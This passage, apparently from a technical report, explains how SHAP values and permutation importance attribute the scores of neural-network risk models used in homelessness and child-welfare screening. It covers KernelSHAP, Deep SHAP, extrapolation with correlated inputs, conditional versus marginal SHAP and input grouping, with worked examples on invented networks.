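Log-odds are convenient for a logistic regression because the model is a sum on that scale. Marginal SHAP then gives each input its weight times the difference between the client's value and the background average. If the weight on earlier referrals is 0.4 and the average is two, a family with five referrals gets 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2 for that input. Probabilities are easier to explain to staff, but the same 1.2 in log-odds changes a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. An explanation should state its scale, because a bar labelled "+0.6" could mean a rise of 60 percentage points or a rise of 0.6 in log-odds, which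 is much smaller.

### KernelSHAP

The formula requires the network's output for every possible set of known inputs. Each input is either known or unknown, so *d* inputs give 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2*ᵈ* sets. Our network has four sets. The ten-input network tested in Calgary would have 1,024, which is easy to handle, and 29 inputs would give more than 500 million. The 126 inputs kept in Allegheny's second model would give about 85 trillion trillion trillion. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), exact computation is feasible only below about 20 to 25 inputs, so networks with more inputs need an approximation.

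KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the network as a sealed box and fits a weighted regression to a sample of the sets:

1. Draw a set of inputs to treat as known.
2. Fill in the other inputs from the background data, run the network on each completed case, and average the outputs to get *v*.
3. Give the set a weight of (*d* − 1) / (*C* × *k* × (*d* − *k*)), where *k* is the number of known inputs and *C* is the number of different sets of that size.
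4. Repeat for many sets, then fit a weighted sum with one coefficient per input, so that it comes as close as possible to the values of *v*. Force it to equal the reference score when nothing is known and the client's score when everything is.
5. Report the coefficients as the SHAP values.

The weights are largest for very small and very large sets. With ten inputs, a set containing one known input has 70 times the weight of a set containing five. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if it uses all 2ᵈ sets. In our example, the sum must start at 0.10 and end at 0.80, so the two coefficients must add up to 0.70. The outputs for S alone and N alone would give coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.40 too little. Both sets have the same weight, so the regression adds half of the missing 0.40 to each coefficient, giving 0.40 and 0.30.

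LIME also fits a weighted regression, but its weights depend on a width that the developer picks, while the Shapley formula determines the weights in KernelSHAP. The basic form of KernelSHAP has no penalty for large coefficients. The developer still chooses the background data and the number of input sets for KernelSHAP.

That number affects speed. With 2,000 sets and 100 background cases, the network must run 200,000 times for each client. At the speed of London's LIME explanations, this would take roughly 42 seconds, about five times as long as London's team were willing to wait. Merrick and Taly note that the official software warns users who supply more than 100 background cases. When only a few are practical, Chen and colleagues suggest clustering the data so that those few still cover different kinds of people.

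Sampling adds some random error, which researchers have tried to reduce. One older method draws random orders of the inputs and averages the changes directly. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than this method to reach similar accuracy, but they tested this on two decision trees. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proposes a sampling scheme with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy. The guarantee applies once *v* is fixed, so it does not help an agency choose a background.

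### Deep SHAP and gradients

A method that can see inside the network can be much faster. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes credit backwards through the layers. For one client and one background case, it works like this:

1. Run both through the network and record the value of every unit.
2. For each unit, divide the difference in its output by the difference in its total input. The result is a multiplier, which treats the unit as if it were a straight line between the two cases.
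3. Work back from the score to the inputs, multiplying the multipliers and weights along each route and adding up the routes.
4. Multiply each input's total by the difference between the client's value and the background case's value.

The usual software repeats this for each background case and averages the results, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) describes. Each background case needs only one backward pass, so 100 cases need about 100 passes instead of 200,000 runs.

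The straight line in step 2 is the approximation. We can see its effect by building our invented network in two ways:

- score = 0.10 + 0.20S + 0.10N + 0.40 × max(0, S + N − 1)
- score = 0.10 + 0.20S + 0.10N + 0.40 × max(0, 2S + N − 2)

Both formulas give 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80 for the four kinds of client. Exact SHAP uses only those outputs, so it gives S 0.40 and N 0.30 in both cases. Deep SHAP gives the same values for the first formula. In the second, the total inside the last unit rises from −2 to 1 when both inputs switch on, and S supplies two of those three points. Deep SHAP therefore gives S two-thirds of the unit's 0.40 contribution, even though the unit stays at zero unless both inputs are present. S ends up with 0.47 and N with 0.23.

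The values still add up to 0.70, so checking the total would not reveal the error. The second formula is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that Deep SHAP is exact for networks made of linear layers and units of this kind when there is a single reference. Chen and colleagues list Deep SHAP as a biased estimate of marginal SHAP, which fits the example better.

Gradient-based versions use the network's slope, meaning how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients draws a straight line from a reference case to the client and averages the slope for each input along the way. It then multiplies that average by the total change in the input. GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, does the same for many background cases. If *x* is the client, *b* a background case and *α* a random number between 0 and 1, it computes

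*φᵢ* = average of (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × (slope of the score in input *i* at the point *b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))

The software estimates this average from a sample of background cases and points. With a large enough sample, the values again add up to the score minus the average background score. But Integrated Gradients is the Aumann-Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs among quantities that vary continuously, and it can differ from the ordinary Shapley value.

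Yes/no inputs are a problem for Integrated Gradients because the line passes through clients who cannot exist, such as one whose missing-subsidy input is halfway between yes and no. The two formulas above agree for every real client but not for all of these impossible ones, so Integrated Gradients gives 0.40 and 0.30 for the first formula and 0.47 and 0.23 for the second, as Deep SHAP does. Many social-service records are full of yes/no fields, and KernelSHAP has an advantage there because it tries only values that occur in the data, although it can combine them in unrealistic ways.

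### Inputs spread over months

In London's network, "shelter nights" is six inputs, one for each month of history. SHAP can give each month its own value, but a list with six entries for shelter nights and six for case management is hard to read. The developer can add up the monthly values or treat the six months as a single input that is either known or unknown, and the two methods give different answers.

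The total credit SHAP gives to shelter nights can depend on how finely the developer divides the calendar. Suppose a network adds 0.60 to the score only if a client had many shelter nights in each of the last two months and has no subsidy. SHAP splits the 0.60 equally among the three conditions, so each gets 0.20 and the two months together get 0.40. If we treat the months as one input, shelter nights and the subsidy get 0.30 each. If the network required many nights in each of six months, shelter nights would get 0.51 when added up month by month but still 0.30 as a single input. Grouping the months is probably better for comparing shelter nights with the subsidy, but finding out whether old or recent nights raised the score requires keeping them separate.

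Another option is to replace the time steps with inputs that summarise the past. In *Predicting Consumer Default*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2019) used a neural network on credit records with inputs such as the worst payment status in the last six months. Each summary would get one SHAP value. They report that leaving out the earlier time steps did not reduce accuracy. London's results may conflict with this, since precision fell sharply when the team replaced the monthly history with running totals.

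### From one client to a ranking

A developer or auditor usually wants to know which inputs matter across many people. A common way to find out is to average the absolute SHAP values for each input over many clients. This table shows those averages for the four kinds of client in our network, with the same four as the background.

| Client | Score | Shelter nights | Subsidy status |
|---|---|---|---|
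| Many nights, no subsidy | 0.80 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Many nights, subsidy | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Few nights, no subsidy | 0.20 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| Few nights, subsidy | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If we average the SHAP values with their signs, they cancel and neither input appears to matter. If we drop the signs, shelter nights rank first, but the ranking no longer shows whether an input raises or lowers scores. The ranking also depends on who is in the sample. Among the two kinds of client with many nights, both inputs average 0.20, so an agency that explains only its heaviest shelter users would see a tie. It also depends on the background data and scale used to compute the individual SHAP values. Kumar and Chandran found that disagreements between SHAP values on the probability and log-odds scales carried over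 to global rankings.

A high rank means an input moves the scores a lot, whether or not it makes them more accurate. SHAP could rank an input first even if the network had learned a false pattern from it. Sarpong and Commey describe a related method, SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to the network's average error instead of to its scores. Its values measure how much of the network's predictive performance comes from each input, so an input that moves scores without improving them would get little or no credit.

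## How does permutation importance rank the inputs of a neural network?

Permutation importance measures how much less accurate a network becomes when one of its inputs stops carrying information. The developer deals that input's values out at random among past clients and checks how much worse the predictions get. If the forecast depends on shelter nights, giving each client somebody else's shelter nights should damage it. Like SAGE, the method concerns accuracy over many cases, but it needs no Shapley formula:

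1. Take past cases that the network did not see in training and whose outcomes are known. Run the network on them and measure its average error.
2. Shuffle one input's values among the cases and leave everything else in place.
3. Run the network again, measure the new error, and subtract the old one.
4. Repeat with several different shuffles and average the results.
5. Restore the input and move on to the next.

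The network stays the same throughout. Shuffling the number of shelter nights among clients preserves its distribution but removes its connection with the outcomes. Shuffling also removes its connection with the other inputs, so some shuffled records describe clients who could not exist.

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, say that permutation importance takes a lot of computation, but it takes much less than KernelSHAP. With 29 inputs, ten shuffles each and 10,000 test cases, the network runs 2.9 million times. KernelSHAP would need about as many runs to explain the results for 15 clients, based on the 200,000 runs per client worked out in the previous section.

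### From random forests to any model

The statistician Breiman devised permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) for a model made of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases, so it never sees some of them. Breiman shuffled the values of one input among those unseen cases, ran them through the tree, and counted how often the trees' combined prediction was wrong. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error. A forest that used only that vote was wrong 4.3 percent of the time, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

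Neural network researchers had been doing something similar since the late 1990s by adding noise to one input at a time. The version that now applies to any model comes from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of the inputs to each tree, so it doesn't matter what is inside. For input *j*, they compare two average errors:

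*e*(original) = (1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*))

*e*(switched) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ over all pairs *i* ≠ *k* of *L*(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ* with input *j* taken from *xₖ*))

- *n* is the number of cases.
- *f*(*xᵢ*) is the network's output for case *i*, and *yᵢ* is what actually happened.
- *L* is the error measure, for instance the squared difference between the two.

The importance of input *j* is either the difference *e*(switched) − *e*(original) or the ratio *e*(switched) / *e*(original), where a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles. Pairing every case with every other is thorough but slow, since 10,000 cases need almost 100 million runs of the network for each input. A random shuffle estimates the same quantity with 10,000 runs.

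### The two-input network again

We return to the invented network from the previous section, where S means many recent shelter nights and N means no housing subsidy. We assume that the four kinds of client are equally common and that the network's outputs are the true probabilities. We measure error as the squared difference between the output and the outcome, which is 1 if the client becomes chronically homeless and 0 otherwise.

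| Client | Output | Error | Error, S shuffled | Error, N shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| N alone | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.165 |
| S alone | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.335 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.285 |
| Average | | 0.155 | 0.255 | 0.220 |

The original error is above zero because even a correct probability of 0.80 differs from both possible outcomes, 0 and 1. When we shuffle S, half of the clients get the value they already had. The other half get the wrong value, and a client among them with both S and N scores 0.20 instead of 0.80. The importance of shelter nights is 0.255 − 0.155 = 0.100, and the importance of subsidy status is 0.065.

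These numbers can be calculated more simply. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that for a perfect predictor and squared error, an input's importance equals the average squared change in the output when that input is shuffled. The same holds here because the outputs are the true probabilities. Shuffling S changes half the outputs, by 0.20 for clients with a subsidy and by 0.60 for clients without one, so the average squared change across all clients is again 0.100.

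The two importances add up to 0.165, but shuffling S and N together raises the error by only 0.145. The sum is too high because it includes the combined effect of S and N twice. SHAP splits that effect between the two inputs, so SHAP values are additive, unlike permutation importances.

The permutation importance of 0.100 overstates how much the error would rise if the network were built without shelter nights. With S shuffled, the network's error is 0.255, which is higher than the error of about 0.228 from giving every client the average risk of 0.35. This happens because the network still relies on the shelter record after shuffling has replaced it with another client's. A network retrained without S could give clients without a subsidy a risk of 0.50 and the others 0.20, and its error would be 0.205. Dropping the input therefore raises the error by 0.050, half of its permutation importance.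 An agency that wants to know whether it can stop collecting a piece of information should retrain the network without it. Fisher and colleagues distinguish the two measurements because retraining compares two models, while shuffling tests only one.

### No direction and no individual client

Permutation importance does not show whether an input raises or lowers the score. If the developer recorded "has a subsidy" instead of "no subsidy" and the network adjusted accordingly, the importance would still be 0.065. A negative importance means only that the predictions improved after the shuffle. This can happen by chance with a useless input. If it persists, the network may be treating a sign of safety as a sign of risk, perhaps because the clients have changed since training.

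The ranking also doesn't explain any individual score. Statisticians have defined local versions, such as the one in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which compares the error for one case with the error after redrawing one of its inputs. But these versions require a known outcome. Suppose that a client with both S and N scored 0.80 and did become chronically homeless. The error was 0.04, and redrawing S raises it to 0.34 on average, so S gets an importance of +0.30. If the same client, with the same score, had found housing, the error would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.34, and S would get −0.30. For a client who came in today, nobody will know the outcome for six months, so there is no error to measure. Developers and auditors can use the method, but a caseworker considering one client needs a different one.

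### Rare outcomes and the choice of error measure

The ranking depends on how the developer measures error, especially when the outcome is rare. For example, a network might flag clients who spent many nights in a shelter in both of the past two months, unless they have a move-in date for housing. The developer might test it on 1,000 clients, 50 of whom become chronically homeless.

| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
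|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 60 | 40 | 97.0% | 80% |
| Last month's nights shuffled | 30 | 10 | 94.0% | 20% |
| Move-in dates shuffled | 104 | 38 | 92.2% | 76% |

Shuffling last month's nights leaves few clients with two heavy months in a row, so the network misses most of the people it used to find. Shuffling the move-in dates removes them from long-stay clients who were about to leave, so the network wrongly flags these clients. The move-in date ranks higher by accuracy, the share of all clients classified correctly, which falls 4.8 points when the dates are shuffled and 3.0 when last month's nights are. Last month's nights rank far higher by recall, with a loss of 60 points compared with 4 for the move-in date.

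AUC can produce a third ranking because it depends partly on how the network orders the clients it does not flag. If the network also used age to order those clients, shuffling age would change no flags, so its importance would be zero under both accuracy and recall. But the ten missed clients are a fifth of the positives, so shuffling age could lower AUC by up to about 0.10, which would rank age above the move-in date.

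Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, tested the problem on simulated data with 15 inputs that were related to the outcome and 50 that were not. When 1 percent of 500 cases were positive, importance based on the error rate separated the related inputs from the unrelated ones no better than chance, while importance based on AUC still did better than chance. They explain that a forest trained on such data rarely predicts the rare outcome, so shuffling an input seldom changes predictions for the majority, which dominates the average. With 1,000 cases, neither measure got much worse until fewer than 10 percent were positive. These results come from tree models. Positive records are also rare in London's data, but its network is probably less affected because it had far more data and its training made it more likely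 to flag people.

Breiman also came to doubt the use of error counts to measure importance. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, he and Adele Cutler wrote in 2003 that the counts were too volatile when there were many inputs. They recommended using the margin instead, which is the probability the model gives to the true outcome minus the highest probability it gives to any other outcome.

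The ranking can depend on the performance measure even when the outcome is common. Albanesi and Vamossy tested their credit model, which averages a neural network with a set of decision trees, on data in which about a third of people defaulted. They shuffled each input ten times on 100,000 test cases. The age of a person's oldest account ranked first and the monthly payment on first mortgages ranked sixth when importance was measured by the model's loss function, but the mortgage payment ranked first when it was measured by accuracy.

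An agency should compute permutation importance with the measure it used to choose the network. For London, this would be the weighted average of recall and precision.

### Which cases to shuffle, and how often

For a large neural network, permutation importance is better measured on held-out cases than on training data. Suppose that, by chance, clients born in odd-numbered months were more often chronically homeless in the training data, and a network learnt to add 0.10 to their scores and subtract 0.10 from everyone else's. Shuffling birth month in the training data raises the squared error by 0.02. Among new clients, birth month is unrelated to the outcome, so shuffling it does not change the error and its importance is zero. The textbook chapter *Permutation Feature Importance* recommends unseen data for this reason. Fisher and colleagues show that training data can be safe if the type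 of model is restricted enough, but a large neural network can memorise a lot.

Each random shuffle gives a slightly different answer, so developers report a spread. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, gives a medical example in which the top input has an importance of 0.204 ± 0.050 and body mass index has 0.176 ± 0.048. The gap is smaller than either spread, so their order means little. More shuffles give a steadier average, but they can't make up for a small test set. If the test set has only 50 positive clients, each one accounts for two percentage points of recall.

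The ranking can also vary with training. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different inputs, and they propose reporting an input's highest and lowest importance among all of them. Computing that range for neural networks is still an unsolved problem, but a developer can train the network several times and check whether the ranking holds. London would also need a new ranking after each yearly retraining, because the old one may not describe the current network.

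### Inputs spread over months

Shuffling London's six monthly shelter-night inputs one at a time can make all of them look unimportant. Suppose half of the clients spent many nights in a shelter in all six months and half spent none, and the network correctly adds 0.10 to the score for each heavy month. Shuffling a single month changes half of the scores by 0.10, so its importance, measured as the increase in mean squared error, is 0.005. The importances of the six months add up to 0.03. Giving each client another client's complete six-month history instead changes half of the scores by 0.60, for an importance of 0.18.

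The formula allows this because *j* can stand for a group of inputs. The developer should move the six values together, so that each history stays intact, along with any total calculated from them. If the total stayed in place, the network could still use it to recover the client's real history.

### How the ranking differs from averaged SHAP values

Averaged SHAP values measure how far an input moves the scores, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy depends on it. Both rank shelter nights first in the two-input network. If the useless birth-month pattern is added to that network, birth month gets an average SHAP value of 0.10, half that of shelter nights, and a permutation importance of zero on new clients. Both numbers are correct, and the difference between them gives a developer good reason to suspect overfitting. The SHAP value is also the one that matters to a client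 whose birth month raised their score.

SHAP and permutation importance can rank inputs differently even if the network has learnt nothing false. Suppose that 2 percent of clients have just left hospital, and the network rightly adds 0.50 to their scores. Half of all clients are over 50, and it rightly adds 0.06 to theirs. Age has the higher average SHAP value, 0.03 against 0.02. With squared error, leaving hospital has about five times the permutation importance, 0.010 against 0.002, because squaring gives more weight to large changes in the score. Both methods still give the hospital record a small number, although it can decide the score of anyone it applies to. Many social-service fields are empty for nearly everyone, and a low rank is little guide to how much a field matters for the few people who have an entry.

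SHAP and permutation importance can both rank inputs well when the inputs are independent. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a Bank of England staff blog post, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) generated data from 50 independent inputs with known weights and trained four kinds of model, including a neural network. Over 500 repetitions, both methods put the inputs in nearly the right order.

On real records, permutation importance and SHAP can rank inputs differently. In Albanesi and Vamossy's credit data, the worst payment status on any account ranked first by SHAP, but the two inputs that describe a person's worst status ranked 12th and 21st by permutation importance. Some of that gap arises because they added together the SHAP values of closely correlated inputs but shuffled each input separately.

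## What goes wrong when inputs move together?

Closely related inputs, like the payment records in that credit data, are normal in welfare records too. An agency's database usually holds separate tables for people, shelter stays and referrals, and a developer flattens them into one row per person before training. The row may contain both monthly shelter nights and their total, or both a child's age and a yes/no input for each age band. If a date of birth is missing, the row may contain a missing-data code and a placeholder age. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) points out that flattening discards the database's rules about which values can occur together. Other inputs are related through people's circumstances. For instance, someone who spends many nights in a shelter seldom has a housing subsidy.

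Permutation importance and marginal SHAP both break these relationships. If the developer shuffles the six-month total by itself, a client with 20 nights in every month can end up with a total of 3. If the placeholder age is zero, shuffling the ages creates parents who are zero years old. In a model with five equally common age bands, shuffling the input for one band leaves 32 percent of children with two bands or none.

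Marginal SHAP creates similar records by mixing a client's values with those of a background case. The background values are at least consistent with each other, because they come from one person. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also list a "joint-marginal" version that draws each background value separately, so even those values can contradict one another.

Running a model on records unlike its training data is called extrapolation. Training corrects a network's output for the kinds of people in the training data, and its output for any other kind of person is a side effect of those corrections.

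### Two networks with the same scores

Suppose half of an agency's clients have both S (many recent shelter nights) and N (no housing subsidy), and the other half have neither. Network A is the two-input network from the previous sections. Network B gives every real client the same score as A.

| Kind of client | Share of real clients | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Half | 0.10 | 0.10 |
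| N alone | None | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| S alone | None | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both | Half | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two networks have the same accuracy and flag the same people at any cut-off. Their explanations differ.

| | S in A | N in A | S in B | N in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, client with both | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Permutation importance | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.185 | 0.010 |

The average score is 0.45 in both networks. When SHAP reveals S for a client with both inputs, it fills in N from the background, where half of the clients have a subsidy. The average output becomes (0.80 + 0.30)/2 = 0.55 in A and (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70 in B. The whole difference comes from the score for someone with many nights and a subsidy, and no such client exists. Permutation importance has the same problem, because every shuffle that changes a client's S or N turns that client into one of the two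 impossible kinds.

So a caseworker using A would see that the missing subsidy mattered almost as much as the shelter nights, while a caseworker using B would see that it hardly mattered, even though no real case could reveal the difference between the networks.

The SHAP values still describe the two formulas correctly, and the difference could become important. If the city began giving subsidies to heavy shelter users, some people would have S alone, and A would score them 0.30 while B scored them 0.60. A developer should want to know this before the policy changes, but it doesn't affect the score a screener sees for a current client.

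### How much damage extrapolation does

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values to measure their importance would make the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

They tested this on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, linear models and small neural networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 cases, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the same order for every type of model. Then they made two of the inputs with a weight of 1 strongly correlated (0.9). In the forests and the networks, these two ranked above the other inputs with the same weight,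 and often above one with a weight of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order.

The problem disappeared in larger samples when the correlations were weak. When they were strong, the ranks of the two inputs fell as the sample grew but were still too high at 5,000 cases.

Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 networks on simulated data with two correlated inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. The networks' outputs varied much more in regions with few or no training cases. The same thing happened with A and B, because similar training can leave networks free to differ on combinations of inputs that nobody has. The random forests erred more consistently, because a tree scores an unfamiliar case by averaging training cases that may be unlike it. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), a later version of the paper, makes the same argument.

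Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with a different neural network and found less distortion. The correlated inputs had an importance close to 0.167, which is also their value when all the inputs are independent. The random forest still exaggerated their importance. Shuffling the inputs of the true formula without restriction would also give 0.167, so the neural network seems to have extrapolated almost perfectly, helped by an outcome that really was a weighted sum. Borgonovo and colleagues compare these results with a "ground truth" of 0.033, a fifth of the network's figure, but that value measures only what a correlated input contributes that the other inputs don't already contain.

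Their results on real data, 506 records of house values in Boston, are more mixed. In a network with two layers of seven units, the most important inputs were access to highways and the property tax rate. Unrestricted shuffling gave highway access about four times the importance it had under their preferred restriction, but the same two inputs stayed at the top. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the overall effect on the network and on a random forest as low.

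The worst failure came from a linear regression that also used the products of pairs of inputs. In thousands of dollars, the model valued one house at 6.0, but the tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference score, so other inputs needed large negative values to cancel it. To compute these values, the software ran the model on altered versions of the house, and the model valued one of them at about −1,000. Extrapolation can therefore affect a readable model more than a neural network. The effect on a particular network has to be measured, and neither of these papers used social-service records.

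### Restricting the shuffle

One remedy is to shuffle an input only among similar clients. For example, a developer could group clients by their earlier shelter use and shuffle last month's shelter nights within each group. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this works when there are few other inputs to match on. When there are many, the groups must be broad to contain enough people, so the shuffle can again produce unrealistic records.

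Borgonovo and colleagues propose a more elaborate procedure:

1. Replace each input's values with scores on a bell curve, so that a client's rank among the others stays the same.
2. Predict one input's score from all the other inputs.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The remainder is the part that the other inputs can't account for.
4. Shuffle the remainders among the clients and add them back to the predictions.
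5. Convert the results back to the original units and measure how much the error rises.

A client's shelter nights would be replaced by the number predicted from the rest of their record, plus the difference between another client's actual and predicted nights. In the simulation, this method brought the neural network's importances for the correlated inputs close to 0.033. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the inputs are related by a Gaussian copula, a standard way of linking variables through correlated bell curves. Yes/no codes and exact totals, which are common in welfare data, may fit this model poorly.

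Restricting the shuffle also changes what the number measures. In networks A and B, S predicts N exactly, so the remainder is always zero and both inputs get an importance of zero. Shuffling within groups gives the same result, because everyone with N also has S. Retraining without S would not make the predictions worse either, since N contains the same information. An agency could conclude from these zeros that it can stop collecting both records, and would then lose all the information the network used. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* also objects that the restricted version can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated inputs.

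Hooker and Mentch found that restricted shuffling, dropping an input and retraining, and shuffling an input before retraining gave similar rankings, and that all three reduced the importance of correlated inputs. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle two related inputs together and then retrain. These methods all take more work than ordinary shuffling because the developer must train another network or model how the inputs are related.

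### Conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP applies a similar restriction to one client's score. As Sarpong and Commey set out, the two versions of SHAP differ in how they define *v*(*K*), the network's output when it knows only the inputs in *K*:

- marginal: *v*(*K*) = average of *f*(client's values for *K*, background values for the rest)
- conditional: *v*(*K*) = average of *f*(*X*) over people who share the client's values for *K*

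The two averages are the same if the inputs are independent, but they differ in our example. Everyone with S also has N and scores 0.80, so revealing S raises the conditional average from 0.45 to 0.80, and revealing N afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order, N adds 0.35 and S adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.175. The result is the same for A and B because the calculation never runs either network on a case with only S or only N.

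The drawback of conditional SHAP is that it can credit an input the network ignores. Network C, for example, returns 0.80 for clients with S and 0.10 for everyone else, regardless of N. C also gives the same outputs as A and B for every real client, so conditional SHAP again gives N 0.175. Marginal SHAP correctly gives S 0.35 and N zero.

Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute. A database may contain nobody who matches a client on a dozen inputs, so the software has to estimate what such people would be like. It might give more weight to the most similar background cases, assume that the inputs follow a bell curve, or train a second neural network to make the estimate. Lee and colleagues warn that errors in this estimate carry over into the attributions. For rankings across many people, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two current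 software packages offer conditional values but no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

A report that mentions only "SHAP" probably means the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional average, but the calculation they proposed for practical use ignores the relationships between inputs (*shapr*, 2025). Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for tree models, use the marginal version by default.

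### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP to recommend. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the question being asked. Marginal SHAP gives credit only to inputs that the model uses, which makes it true to the model. Conditional SHAP is true to the data because it shares credit among inputs that carry the same information.

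Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model, because it is related to the inputs that were. They suggest a use for this behavior. If an agency has excluded race from a model, a conditional value for race could show that other inputs are standing in for it. They add that simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations directly, can also find such stand-ins.

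Marginal and conditional SHAP each did better in one of two further experiments. In the first, Chen and colleagues used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default, and set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when marginal SHAP ranked the inputs. The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because the model had tended to pick one gene from a related group and ignore the rest.

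The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Setting one input to its average while leaving related inputs alone is very close to what marginal SHAP does, so the test probably favored marginal SHAP. All the models were also linear (on the log-odds scale, for the loans). A linear model applies the same linear formula to impossible people as to real ones, so these experiments could not show the problem that separates A from B.

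Rozenfeld (2024) takes a firmer position in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, arguing that each version makes hidden assumptions to replace missing causal information, that the conditional version is unsound from a causal perspective, and that developers should prefer the marginal one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* defends the conditional version for a different purpose, finding out which inputs carry information about the prediction in the actual population. For that purpose, it treats extrapolation as a real drawback.

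Marginal SHAP is better suited to a screener who wants to know whether the model relied on old records, because conditional SHAP could give weight to records that the network ignores. But marginal SHAP might depend on the network's outputs for combinations of inputs that no real person has, so it is worth computing both. In network A, the results are close. Marginal SHAP gives the two inputs 0.20 and 0.15, and conditional SHAP gives them 0.175 each. In network B, marginal SHAP gives S six times as much as N, while conditional SHAP gives them equal values. The total is 0.35 under either method, but the developer can see from such a gap that the split between the two inputs depends on the method.

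### Grouping related inputs

A developer can avoid the split by treating S and N as one input called "housing situation", like the six months of shelter nights in the previous sections. Neither method then creates an impossible person. In networks A, B and C, the group has a SHAP value of 0.35 for a client with both S and N, and its permutation importance is 0.245.

Related inputs can also confuse the people who read explanations. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built explanation displays for a child welfare tool in Colorado. Its LASSO model used a child's age in years as well as separate yes/no inputs such as "less than 1 year old". An age band could have a large contribution while the age in years had none, which confused the screeners. One display also let them change the age without changing the band. Zytek and colleagues merged the related inputs and added up their contributions.

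Adding up the contributions of grouped inputs afterwards works for a linear model because each input's contribution is separate from the others. In a neural network, combinations of inputs that no real client has can affect the SHAP values of inputs outside the group. Suppose network A also added 0.60 to the score of anyone with case management who has S but not N. No client fits that description, so case management changes no real client's score. But if half of the clients have case management, regardless of S and N, marginal SHAP would give it 0.025 for a client with all three inputs. Adding the values for S and N together afterwards would not remove that 0.025, while grouping S and N before the calculation would give case management zero.

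RelShap keeps related inputs separate but enforces the exact rules between them. Lee and colleagues explain the rejection of a 35-year-old loan applicant by a tree model that used both age and life stage. Ordinary SHAP filled in some records as "aged 35, older" and ranked life stage as the most important input, with a value of about 0.23. RelShap fills in "middle" whenever the age is known to be 35, so life stage got exactly zero and age ranked first. The zero means that life stage adds nothing once the age is known; it doesn't prove that the model never uses life stage. The software can find many such rules automatically, including those for totals and sets of yes/no codes.

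Grouping also has drawbacks. A single bar for housing can't show whether shelter nights or the missing subsidy raised the score, and a caseworker may be able to act on only one of them. Grouping also doesn't account for relationships between groups. If older clients tend to have higher incomes, filling in age and income separately still produces unusual people, and a developer who kept merging related inputs might end up with one group containing the whole record. Developers can sensibly start with inputs that determine each other exactly, such as ages and age bands, monthly counts and totals, and missing-data codes and placeholders. They can drop some of these before training, so that the network never receives an age band that could contradict the client's age, such as a 35-year-old marked as older.

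Missing-data codes can be confusing even when grouped with related inputs. One of the Colorado screeners saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a score, and could not imagine that missing dates were protective. Grouping the code with the parents' ages would have prevented impossible combinations, but the lower score would still have puzzled the screener.

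## Does the explanation describe what the network does?

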